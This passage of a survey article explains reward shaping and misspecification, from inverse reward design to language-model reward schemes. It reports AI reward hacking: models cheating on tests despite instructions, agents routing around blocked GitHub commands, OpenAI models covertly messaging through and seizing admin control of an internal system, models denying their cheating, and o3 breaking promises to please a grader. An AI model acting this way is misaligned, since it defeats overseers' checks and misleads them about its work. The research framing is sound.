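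Hacking also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. The evaluator METR estimates how long a task a model can handle, measured by the time a human would need to do it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

### Reading the reward as evidence

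One response is to build an agent that doesn't take the written reward literally. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a method called inverse reward design. The agent treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(wish | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | wish, test environment) × P(wish)

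Suppose the designer of the delivery robot tested it in a park full of grass but with no wet cement, and wrote a reward that mentions neither. In the city, the robot can gain 1 point by crossing grass or wet cement. Crossing either one loses 5 points if the designer minds, and the robot initially thinks there is a 50% chance of that.

A designer who minded the robot driving over grass would probably have noticed it doing so. Suppose such a designer would still have left out the penalty 10% of the time, while one who didn't mind would always have left it out. The probability that the designer minds falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%, and the expected penalty for crossing is 0.45. For wet cement, both kinds of designer would have written the same reward, so the probability stays at 50% and the expected penalty is 2.5. The robot therefore crosses the grass and goes around the cement.

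An agent like this could also learn a teacher's wish from policy-invariant shaping, because a teacher who writes a score for keeping clear of people probably wants the robot to keep clear of them.

The method depends on a realistic model of how people write rewards. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) studies the related problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. Several rewards usually fit the same behaviour, and the models that connect people's wishes to their actions are always partly wrong. Inferring wishes from written rewards is difficult for the same reasons. For example, most of the experts in the Hungry Thirsty study rated each state by itself, so an agent that assumed they had added up the rewards correctly would draw the wrong conclusions about what they wanted.

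The agent must also be able to consider the missing wish. If wet cement isn't among the things it thinks a designer could care about, no amount of evidence will make it go around the cement. Hadfield-Menell found a similar limit for a robot that learns from a person's orders. If the robot's model of the person leaves out something the person cares about, the robot keeps making mistakes indefinitely.

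### Constraints and limits on optimisation

A designer can also forbid the agent to change anything that the reward doesn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works in their model if, with the other attributes fixed, the reward values the included ones as the person does. In the square-root example, the robot would have to leave b at 36, so it would stop at a = 64 with a utility of 14. But the robot needs to know what b is to leave it alone, and in practice the list of such attributes is long and partly unknown. The penalty for side effects described earlier, which uses random auxiliary rewards, is meant to work without such a list.

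With language models, a designer can state a constraint in words, but models don't reliably follow it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text games with built-in loopholes. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced hacking but didn't stop it, and most models hacked more as the games got harder. In 2025 METR tests cited by Rogero, a model hacked in 80% of attempts. The rate stayed at 80% when the prompt said "Please do not cheat", and rose to 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the designer had probably intended.

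Technical barriers are stronger than instructions, but agents may get around them. Rogero reports that when the team behind the Qwen models blocked some commands for accessing the code-sharing site GitHub, agents tried other commands.

Another option is to limit how hard the agent optimises. The simplest way is to stop early, but as the square-root example shows, the designer can't tell from the reward when to stop. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy that already behaves acceptably, and requires the written reward to correlate with the true one on the states and actions that policy produces. It defines reward hacking as optimising the written reward and getting a lower true return than the base policy. This standard is much less demanding than Skalse's, because it ignores most of the policies an agent would never try.

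The correlation is weak evidence about behaviour that the base policy never shows, so the agent has to stay close to that policy. This protects wishes that the base policy already satisfies, even if nobody has written them down, but the agent may miss improvements that require very different behaviour.

### Revising the reward as gaps appear

Lawyers and economists have long dealt with contracts that can't cover everything, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to such a contract. When a farmer agrees to deliver peas next Tuesday for a fixed price, neither side intends the buyer to pay for rotten peas or the farmer to deliver after a hurricane destroys the crop, even though the contract covers neither case.

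Contracts have gaps because people can't foresee every circumstance, drafting takes effort, and courts can't verify some of the things that matter. Rewards have gaps for similar reasons, but the third is an engineering problem, since designers can't reward something that no known method can teach the agent to recognise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore call misspecification "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

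Parties to a contract sometimes leave a gap on purpose and plan to renegotiate when they know more. A designer can likewise plan to revise a reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how this could work, with the person changing the reward at regular intervals to cover the attributes that would currently add the most utility for a given amount of resources.

In the square-root example, this is always the scarcer attribute. The person first rewards *a* until it catches up with *b* at 36, and then switches between the two as they rise together. Both end at 50, which gives the highest possible utility, about 14.1. A single fixed reward for *a* reached 14 at best, and only if someone stopped the robot at the right time.

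The robot must not waste resources, and it must change the world slowly enough for the person to react. A wasteful robot could destroy a lot of b for a tiny gain in a before the next revision, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The robot must also let the person revise the reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an agent that expects a revision may have reason to hide information that would lead to one.

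*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats revision more formally. Under the assumptions of its theorem, the best policy for the repaired reward is never worse than a reference policy, so the repaired reward is not hackable in the weaker sense used in *Correlated Proxies*.

Someone has to notice the gap before it can be closed. AISI found that models often didn't admit to cheating when asked, and that they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Even a known gap may be hard to close. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models used an internal software system to pass messages to each other for more than two months, and later gained administrator control of it. OpenAI discovered this in July 2026, removed the models' access and fixed the vulnerabilities, but within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system.

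Courts and customs also supply contract terms that the parties never wrote down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to fill gaps in a similar way, by learning how people connect an incomplete agreement to the norms around it. Current language models have learned many of these norms but don't always follow them. AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then take it anyway.

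### Do trained agents pursue the reward at all?

The theorems above describe agents that maximise the written reward. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that training usually doesn't produce such agents. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens the robot's habits of noticing rubbish and picking it up. When the robot later understands that it could press the button itself, it has no particular reason to do so, because wanting the button pressed never led to reward.

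Some algorithms have been proven to find the policy with the highest return, but Turner objects that the proofs require far more exploration than is realistic. A person who never tries a drug doesn't become addicted to it, no matter how rewarding it would be.

Turner mentions shaping as the clearest counterexample to the view that rewards represent what the designer ultimately values. Someone who rewards a robot for approaching the exit doesn't care about the approach itself and only wants to train a useful habit. If rewards are used to train habits, a proof that shaping leaves the best policies unchanged is weak evidence about which habits the agent will acquire. The agent might still develop a lasting preference for keeping clear of people. Even when shaping does change the objective, the agent might not learn the loop that earns the most reward.

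The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments. He argued that if a system understands the world well, it will tend to earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favour the first policy over time. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, suggested that this depends on how often the reward differs from the task. An agent could plausibly learn to care about the task if the reward matches it everywhere except when the agent seizes control of the reward. This is less plausible if the two differ slightly all the time, because the agent then regularly gains by thinking about the reward. Hand-written shaping rewards often differ from the real aim in this way.

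Examples of reward hacking don't show whether a model cares about reward, because a model that writes code to pass the tests without solving the problem may only have learned that habit. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents about the grader, the program that scores the model's answers. The documents gave the copies opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, and the researchers then checked whether the copies behaved differently.

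In one task, the model had to break a promise to its supervisor in order to finish its work. The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

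The documents also told the models that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewards. The later version mostly followed the grader. This supports Christiano's prediction that training favours attention to reward, at least for models that already know what a grader is. The experiment can't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

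In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes takes a position between the two. An agent that plans ahead judges its plans by a learned estimate of their value, not by the reward itself, and the two can differ in new situations. The agent may keep motives that don't match the reward if training stops early, but with long enough training its motives fit the reward closely, including the reward's mistakes. Byrnes expects early stopping alone to be too crude and offers no complete solution.

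Byrnes also argues that rewards based only on visible behaviour and the state of the world can't distinguish honesty from not getting caught. State scores have this weakness whenever they depend on sensor readings. If the delivery robot uses its camera to measure its distance to the nearest person, it can raise its score by moving away from people or by pointing the camera at a wall.

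## Can an AI model write the shaping reward from a description?

An AI model can often turn a short description into a shaping reward that helps an agent learn, but a single attempt is unreliable. The evidence comes almost entirely from simulated robots and small games. Most studies check only whether the agent completes the task, which doesn't show whether the reward matches what the person meant.

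The teacher has much less to do, because they can state the principle in words instead of choosing a feature, shape, scale and weight. A language model, or a vision language model that also accepts images, then turns the description into a numerical reward. It can write the whole reward as code, write a function that measures progress, or evaluate situations itself while the agent trains.

### Writing the reward as code

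The best-known early system is from 2023. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues had a language model write rewards for 29 simulated tasks with 10 different robots, including four-legged robots and pairs of hands. The system works in rounds:

1. The model receives a description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions.
2. An agent trains on each function.
3. A separate measure of success grades the trained agents.
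4. The model receives the best function with feedback on its results, and writes a new batch.

After a fixed number of rounds, the system returns the best function it has found. The rounds are necessary because the model's first functions may not run or may work poorly. They also take a lot of computation. In *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions*, Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues (2024) count 80 functions per task, each function with its own training run, on a set of 20 two-handed tasks. The search needed 48 of them to match rewards written by experts.

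For this method, someone has to supply a measure of success as well as a description. If that measure ignores pedestrians, nothing in the search favours a reward that protects them. *VIRAL* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Komlenovic and colleagues, 2025) adds other kinds of feedback. It starts from a written goal or an annotated image, then revises the reward using a person's comments or a video model's description of what the trained agent does.

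### How generated rewards fail

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (May 2026) examines what goes wrong when a language model writes the reward. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote rewards for small grid tasks, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. The table gives average success rates over ten runs.

| Task | No shaping | One attempt | Up to three repairs | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
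| DoorKey, 8 by 8 | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| UnlockPickup | 0% | 16% | 24% | 19% |
| LavaGap | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| FourRooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

The 58% for DoorKey is an average of very different results, since some functions nearly always worked and others hardly ever did. In the last two tasks, agents did better without shaping.

A common and especially damaging mistake was what the study calls reward flooding. One function for DoorKey gave 0.02 for every step forward, so the agent walked in circles collecting these rewards and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 0.02 at every step has a discounted total of 0.02/0.01 = 2. If the goal is worth 1, an agent standing next to it earns more by continuing to walk than by finishing, even if it misses some bonuses when it turns.

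A one-time bonus, such as 0.2 for picking up the key, does less harm because the agent can't earn it again by going in circles. It can still lead the agent to take a detour, as in the corridor, but only one that reduces its task reward by at most 0.2.

The other common mistake was misunderstanding the environment, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. Bonuses too small to have any effect were rarer.

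To repair a function, the system trains an agent on it for 500 episodes and applies simple rules to the results. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, it warns of possible reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. The model receives its old code, the results and any warning, and writes a new version.

These repairs are probably less effective than the table suggests, because the repair prompts also included a general list of common mistakes. When the model received only the success rate and average reward, DoorKey reached 69% and KeyCorridor 12%. With the general list but no specific warnings, they reached 88% and 71%, results that are not clearly different from those of the full method.

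In a fairer comparison, the model had the same list and a complete description of the environment for its first attempt. The comparison covered these two tasks and three models (Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). Repairs then changed the average success rate by between −6 and +16 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the model in advance what tends to go wrong.

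The warnings can also do harm. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the environment had no success signal, so the success rate was always zero. Because rewards were high, the system warned of reward hacking in every round, which led the model to remove useful parts of the reward.

### Measuring progress

A model has less to get wrong if it only has to write a function that measures progress. Sarukkai and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a one-sentence task description, a list of the available measurements and a few helper functions for distances. For a task in which two hands grip and turn a cup, a good progress function returns one number for the grip and another for the rotation.

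Their system divides the range of progress into small intervals and, rather than using these numbers as rewards, gives a bonus proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to the current interval so far. The bonus for the hundredth visit is therefore a tenth of the bonus for the first. This encourages the agent to seek unfamiliar levels of progress, and nobody has to decide how much to reward each part of the task.

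With four progress functions per task, the average success rate was 59%, slightly higher than *Eureka* achieved with 80 reward functions. When Sarukkai and colleagues used the sum of the progress numbers as the reward, the average fell to 45%, although they ran that version only once per task.

Two further tests suggest that the model was better at choosing what to measure than at choosing numbers, but needed some help with both. When it had to set the intervals itself, it chose the wrong ranges for the cup task, and success fell from 97% to 0%. Without the helper functions, it mixed an object's speed into the progress measure for a catching task, and success fell from 76% to 0%.

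Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, use a progress function as a potential. In a single reply, GPT-4o writes three things:

- a list of subtasks, such as "move to object" and "grasp object"
- a function that works out from the state which subtask the robot is on
- a function that measures progress on the whole task

The robot's reward is the discounted change in progress plus a bonus for success, and the robot also receives the current subtask as an input. In two of the harder tasks, including lifting a peg upright, this method succeeded nearly every time, while the comparison methods succeeded less than 15% of the time.

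Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the robot the progress score itself as a reward. The robot's total reward kept rising during training, but its success rate rose at first and then fell. The model's description of progress was the same in both versions, so the difference came from how the system turned that description into a reward.

### Judging images and situations

Code can only use quantities the simulator provides, such as positions and distances. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, from June 2026, avoids this limit by having a model compare images. The person writes only a short description of the goal, such as opening a drawer.

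The system first lets the robot explore and saves images of what happens. It then shows a vision language model random pairs of these images and asks which is closer to the goal. A smaller network learns to give each image a number r that fits the answers. For images i and j, the predicted probability that the model prefers i is

exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ))

The potential is 0.9 × 1/(1 + exp(−r)), or 0 in final states. It stays below 0.9, so it can't exceed the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. An image with r = 0 has a potential of 0.45, and one with r = 1 has about 0.66. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving from the first to the second earns about 0.2. As training continues, the system collects more comparisons and updates the potential.

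The researchers tested this on four tabletop tasks and three kitchen tasks, with five runs each. They compared it with the success reward alone, a dense reward designed by people, and an earlier method that uses the learned number directly as an extra reward. Learning was faster with the new method than with the success reward alone in all seven tasks, though only slightly in two. The new method also beat the human-designed reward in the button-pressing task. The earlier method interfered with learning in several tasks, including button-pressing.

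These gains are surprising because the models were small and often wrong. Their accuracy ranged from 48% for opening a drawer to 75% for opening a microwave, and always choosing the same side would have scored 49.5%. In the tabletop tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time. Gains were slight only in the two tasks where its accuracy was no better than chance.

The researchers then replaced the model with a program whose accuracy they could set. In a door-opening task, learning was clearly faster at 60% accuracy or higher. Even when every answer was wrong, the robot eventually learned the task after a slow start.

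*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, October 2026) applies a similar idea to language models that act in text-based environments, including ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). For each task, a model reads the description and one successful run by an expert, then writes a list of milestones with progress values. For washing a cup, the values might be 0.1 for finding it, 0.25 for picking it up and 0.4 for carrying it to the sink. During training, a second model reads what the agent has done so far and decides which milestone it has reached.

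This second model, Qwen3-VL-32B, identified the right milestone in 87% of ALFWorld cases and 70% of ScienceWorld cases, compared with 20% and 15% for random guessing. When it only had to pick which of two situations was further along, it was right at least 93% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues compared agents that received these progress rewards with agents that learned only from success or failure. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs.

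| Model trained | ALFWorld, outcome only | ALFWorld, with progress | ScienceWorld, outcome only | ScienceWorld, with progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 60.5% | 51.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7% | 72.1% | 66.4% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4% | 53.6% | 43.0% | 46.1% |

The gains are consistent, at 3 to 8 percentage points. But a description alone was not enough here either, because each list of milestones required a successful run. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the milestones and how much from giving each step its own credit, since the agents without progress rewards received the same credit for every step of a run.

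Despite its name, this method is not policy-invariant, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They calculate the change in progress with a discount factor of 0.99, but add up the rewards with a factor of 0.99 × 0.95, so the intermediate scores don't cancel. An agent therefore earns more for making progress early and keeping it, even if the outcome is the same. The final state's score doesn't cancel either, so a failed run that got most of the way still earns credit. This may help the agent learn, but it also means a wrong milestone can change what the agent learns to do.

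### What a potential does and doesn't protect against

If a model's score is a true potential, its mistakes can't change the best policy. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, August 2026) recommends using a potential whenever a language model supplies shaping rewards. In its framework, the model writes a list of subgoals and rates the agent's progress on the current one from 0 to 1. The agent's shaping reward is the discounted change in this rating.

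Their proof doesn't account for changes of subgoal. Suppose the agent picks up a key, which raises its rating for "pick up the key" to 1. The next subgoal is "open the door", and its rating starts at 0.2. The agent receives the discounted value of 1 on arrival but loses only 0.2 on its next step. It keeps most of the difference, so it gains reward by finishing subgoals even if they don't help with the task. The system could avoid this by using the new subgoal's rating on arrival.

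A numerical check on a three-state task doesn't reveal the problem, because its scores don't depend on subgoals. The check also gives the final state a nonzero score. The best policy happened to stay the same with the four sets of scores that Hounwanou and colleagues tried. But if the final state scored −3 and the others 0, finishing would be worth −1.53 and moving back and forth between the first two states about −0.47, so the agent would never finish.

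The pilot experiment didn't test shaping, because Hounwanou and colleagues had to switch it off when rating every step with a language model would have taken weeks on their hardware. They ran a single grid task three times with the model's subgoals and three times without, for 30,000 steps each, although the task usually takes about 500,000 steps to learn. Success rates were 9% with subgoals and 28% without, with widely overlapping uncertainty ranges. The agent never got past its first subgoal, because the model wrote instructions such as "Move down to reach the wall" and the program that checked for completion didn't recognise them.

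Even a correct potential can slow learning if the scores are bad, and a training run may end before the agent recovers.

A potential also can't correct the base reward. In the robot experiments, the simulator determined when the task was complete. If it counted a broken cup in the sink as a success, a good potential would only help the robot learn to break cups sooner. If the base reward leaves out a requirement, such as keeping clear of people, the model has to change the objective to add it, and its mistakes can then change which behaviour is optimal.

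### Does the function match what the person meant?

A robot can complete its task in a way that the person dislikes, so a high success rate isn't enough to answer this question. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) has GPT-4o write an additional reward for how the agent should carry out a task. Its evaluation, which includes user studies, is more direct because it measures whether the resulting behaviour matches the written specification.

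Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) compared the generated function itself with an intended one in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. Their tasks were setting pandemic lockdown rules, giving insulin to people with diabetes and driving on a highway. For each task, they took a known reward function as the intended one and asked Gemini 3 to write another. They used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to check whether the two functions ranked 500 runs in the same order. Giving Gemini an extremely detailed description of the intended reward often produced no better match than giving it no description.

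In their own method, two language models first discuss what might matter and write a small set of features. One model plays a person with a stake in the outcome, and the other plays a facilitator. In the lockdown task, the features could include the number of critically ill people and the strictness of the rules. The system then invents pairs of outcomes that differ in at most two features, such as fewer critical cases under a long, strict lockdown or more cases under looser rules. It sets the features' weights from answers about which outcome in each pair is better.

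The resulting functions matched the intended ones much more closely than those the model wrote directly. This held whether the answers came from the intended function or from a language model that had read a statement of the objectives. The result fits the earlier evidence that models are better at finding relevant features than at choosing numbers for them.

However, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a formula as the intended reward rather than a real person's wishes, so their results don't show how well the method would work for someone who has only a rough idea of what they want. The 500 runs also came from agents at different stages of training on the intended reward, so an agent trained on the generated function might find a loophole that appears in none of them.

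## How are shaping rewards used to train language models?

Developers use shaping rewards to make a language model's responses shorter, better formatted, better reasoned or safer. Most of these rewards change the objective, including some that researchers describe as policy-invariant. They can improve results, but models have learned to collect them by repeating themselves, padding their reasoning or not answering.

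### From grids to text

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field, translate the vocabulary of reinforcement learning as follows:

| Term | In a language model |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the text written so far |
| Action | The next token (a word or part of a word) |
| Next state | The same text with the new token added |
| Policy | The language model itself |
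| Episode | One complete response |
| Discount factor | Nearly always 1 |

The model's choice of tokens is the only source of randomness. Researchers who score reasoning often treat a whole step, such as one line of a calculation, as a single action.

The base reward usually comes at the end of the response. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer or run tests on the code. For open-ended requests, developers train a reward model, a network that learns to score responses from people's choices between pairs of them. A process reward model instead scores each step of the reasoning. To train early versions, people marked every step as right or wrong. Later versions mostly replace these marks with estimates. Another model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as good if enough of these attempts succeed.

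In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes several responses to the same prompt. It then learns from how each response's reward R compares with the others:

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight responses are correct and earn 1, A is about 1.73 for those two and −0.58 for the rest. Training makes responses with a positive A more likely. Every token in a response gets the same credit, whether it belongs to the decisive step or is filler, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. If all eight responses are correct, or all are wrong, A is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, a problem that *SCOPE-RL* (2026) examines. One reason to add extra rewards is that they can give different scores to responses that would otherwise tie.

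### Brevity and format

Long reasoning helps with hard problems but takes more computation and gives errors more chance to build up. Lowering the discount factor, γ, can encourage brevity. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 after T tokens, the return from the first token is γᵀ⁻¹. With γ = 0.999, this is about 0.61 for 500 tokens and 0.37 for 1,000. Yang and colleagues note that hardly anyone has explored this option.

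Developers more often change the reward itself. Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to any response over a token limit and lowers the limit as training goes on. DAPO penalises a response only once it passes a set length, and the penalty grows with the excess.

A flat penalty for every token would be riskier than discounting. Suppose the penalty is 0.001 per token and the model has a 30% chance of solving a problem if it reasons for 1,000 tokens. Trying earns 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 on average, so the model does better by giving up immediately. With a discount factor of 0.999, trying is still worth about 0.11, because a wrong answer earns zero at any length.

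*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives a reward formula that penalises wrong format and repetition. In its example, the answer to a maths problem is 117. A response starts with 1 point for the right answer or 0.6 for 118, a known near miss. Otherwise, a grading model scores its reasoning. The response then loses 0.5 if it doesn't end with the answer in the required box, and 0.3 if it repeats itself without reaching the right answer. A negative total counts as zero.

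The repetition penalty discourages models from "farming" partial credit, which they often do by restating early steps that score. A near miss that repeats itself earns 0.3 instead of 0.6. But a response with a reasoning score of 0.4 and no box already earns zero, so the penalties can't discourage repetition or anything else in it.

### Rules and rubrics for conduct

Principles of conduct are harder to check than length or format. In 2024, OpenAI wanted its models to refuse dangerous requests politely without refusing harmless ones. Human raters had not always conveyed this well. In one experiment, some of them favoured responses about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

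Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke the policy down into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" and "the response is judgmental". A language model estimates the probability φᵢ that each statement is true of a response. The total reward is

R = R₀ + Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ

where R₀ comes from a reward model that judges only helpfulness. (Some of the φᵢ are probabilities for combinations of statements.)

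The researchers wrote rules that rank types of response, generated examples of each type, and fitted the weights wᵢ so that the total reward ranked the examples correctly. In a made-up example, the model should refuse a request, but R₀ is 2 for complying and 0.5 for refusing. With weights of 1 for refusing, −1 for being judgmental and −3 for complying, the total reward is 1.5 for a polite refusal, 0.5 for a judgmental one and −1 for complying.

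Mu and colleagues measured success with an F1 score, which is high only if a model is both safe and useful. The model trained with the rules scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained with human feedback on safety and 95.8 for one trained only to be helpful. The rules did better than human feedback mainly because the model refused fewer harmless requests, while safety was about the same. The rules also depended on a capable grader. The smallest grader they tried judged the statements correctly only 44% of the time, and the largest 94%.

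In 2025 and 2026, researchers used rubrics, which are lists of criteria worth different numbers of points, to extend this approach to open-ended tasks. HealthBench, a set of medical questions published in May 2025, has a rubric for each conversation. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the HealthBench score is the sum of the points for all criteria that apply, including those worth negative points, divided by the total of the positive points.

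Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for advising the patient to see a doctor, 3 for asking about other symptoms and −4 for recommending a dangerous dose. A response that gives the advice and recommends the dangerous dose scores (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125. The same study also used a version that gives credit for avoiding each bad behaviour. Under that version, the same response gets 5 points out of 12, or 0.42. An empty response gets 4 out of 12, or 0.33, although it scored zero under the original formula. Small choices like this affect whether an empty response earns a reward.

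In the study's own rubrics, 90.2% of criteria rewarded the presence of content and 8.6% rewarded the absence of something, compared with 76.1% and 22.5% in HealthBench. The study found the same patterns on HealthBench, but they were weaker, which it links to the more balanced criteria. When a rubric mainly rewards the presence of content, a model can score higher by adding more, even if a shorter response would serve the reader better.

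Writing a rubric for every prompt is also expensive. *Health-SCORE* (2026) instead collects principles that recur across medical questions into reusable rubrics. Models trained with these rubrics did about as well as models trained with criteria that people wrote for each question.

A simpler approach scores a few broad qualities everywhere. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chu, 2026) replaced a single reward model with the weighted sum of five reward models, which score helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, reasoning and fluency. The trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model compares responses, rose from 84.3% to 88.5%.

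### When models collect rewards for steps

Process rewards seem well suited to reasoning because they show where a solution went wrong. But a process reward model scores how good each step looks, and adding up those scores repeats the mistake from the Hungry Thirsty study, because a model can get a higher total reward by writing more steps.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small Qwen model on maths problems, with a reward of 5 for a correct answer plus the sum of the scores for each step. The model learned to write steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", each scoring above 0.9, and then continued with single words and emoji. One such response received a total reward of about 146, so the 5 for a correct answer hardly mattered.

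Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and replaces positive results with zero:

min(score − η, 0)

Good steps then earn nothing and bad ones lose reward, so a model can't gain by adding steps. The other remedy, called Delta, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The last step earns only the reward for a correct answer, and the one before it keeps its full score. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, they earn 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The total is 0.9, the score of the first step, and adding more steps wouldn't change it.

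| Reward | Accuracy on the MATH test |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer and clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| Correct answer and Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answer, clipping and Delta | 31.4% |

The remedies prevented the collapse, but the best version was less than one percentage point better than rewarding correct answers alone.

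More obvious remedies can fail. Gao and colleagues took correct solutions and padded them with repeated or meaningless steps. With a fixed penalty for each step, the padded versions could still earn more than the originals. Another option is to average the step scores, as in a method that *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes:

R = λ × (average step score) + (1 − λ) × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0)

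Averaging the step scores limits the total reward, but filler can still raise it. Two steps that score 0.9 and 0.5 average 0.7. If the model adds ten filler steps that score 0.95 each, the average rises to 0.91.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) judge a solution by its worst step instead of by the sum of its step scores. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3. With summation, the first step gets credit for the total, 1.5, even though the solution contains an error. Under the new rule, the first three steps, up to and including the error, each get −0.5, and the fourth gets 0. Adding more good steps doesn't help, because they can't raise the minimum.

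With the usual sums of step scores, training collapsed at step 25 because the model had learned to write high-scoring remarks about how to approach the problem without solving it. With the minimum, training on step scores alone worked about as well as training on checked answers and needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy. But reward hacking still appeared eventually, and the model began to write "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The process reward model gave these responses high scores because it reads from left to right and couldn't detect that no solution would follow.

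Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this. The largest maths model then averaged 53.3% accuracy over five benchmarks, compared with 48.3% when all the answers were checked and no step scores were used. Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. Two other models gained about 3 to 4 points. Training with this combination still collapsed when Cheng and colleagues doubled the step scores, after the model produced long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted. They tried giving zero reward to responses that a repetition detector flagged, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

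### Steps as progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward each step for how much it raises the chance of a correct answer. A repeated step earns nothing under this rule, because it leaves the chance unchanged. The chance depends on who finishes the solution, so they use a separate "prover" model:

process reward = prover's chance of success after the step − its chance before the step

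The prover must be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose a step raises the trained model's own chance of success from 10% to 30%. A prover that makes K attempts and keeps any correct one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| Attempts by the prover (K) | Chance before | Chance after | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 0.20 |
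| 4 | 34% | 76% | 0.42 |
| 32 | 97% | Almost 100% | 0.03 |

The strongest prover gives little information about whether a step was useful, because it would probably have solved the problem anyway. A very weak prover fails with or without the step. Setlur and colleagues show that when a model serves as its own prover, its training updates are the same as with the outcome reward alone.

Setlur and colleagues found that adding progress rewards when training two Gemma models raised accuracy by more than 7% over rewarding the outcome alone, and the models needed about a sixth as much training data to reach the same accuracy. The smaller Gemma model was the better prover for both. When the researchers instead rewarded the strong prover's chance of success itself, the trained models only rephrased the question. The rephrasing scored highly without making any progress because a strong prover could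 still solve the problem from there.

### One reward for the whole response

GRPO often uses a single reward for each response. This has a surprising consequence for policy-invariant shaping. Without discounting, the changes in state score over a response add up to

Φ(finished response) − Φ(prompt)

If the finished response scores zero, as the invariance theorem requires, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(prompt). This total is the same for every response to the prompt, so subtracting the group mean in GRPO cancels it. The shaping then has no effect, not even on the speed of learning. If the finished response keeps its score, the shaping only adds a bonus for that response.

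Suppose the prompt scores 0.2 and the model writes four responses:

| Response | Base reward | Final score | Above or below the mean, final score set to zero | Above or below the mean, final score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
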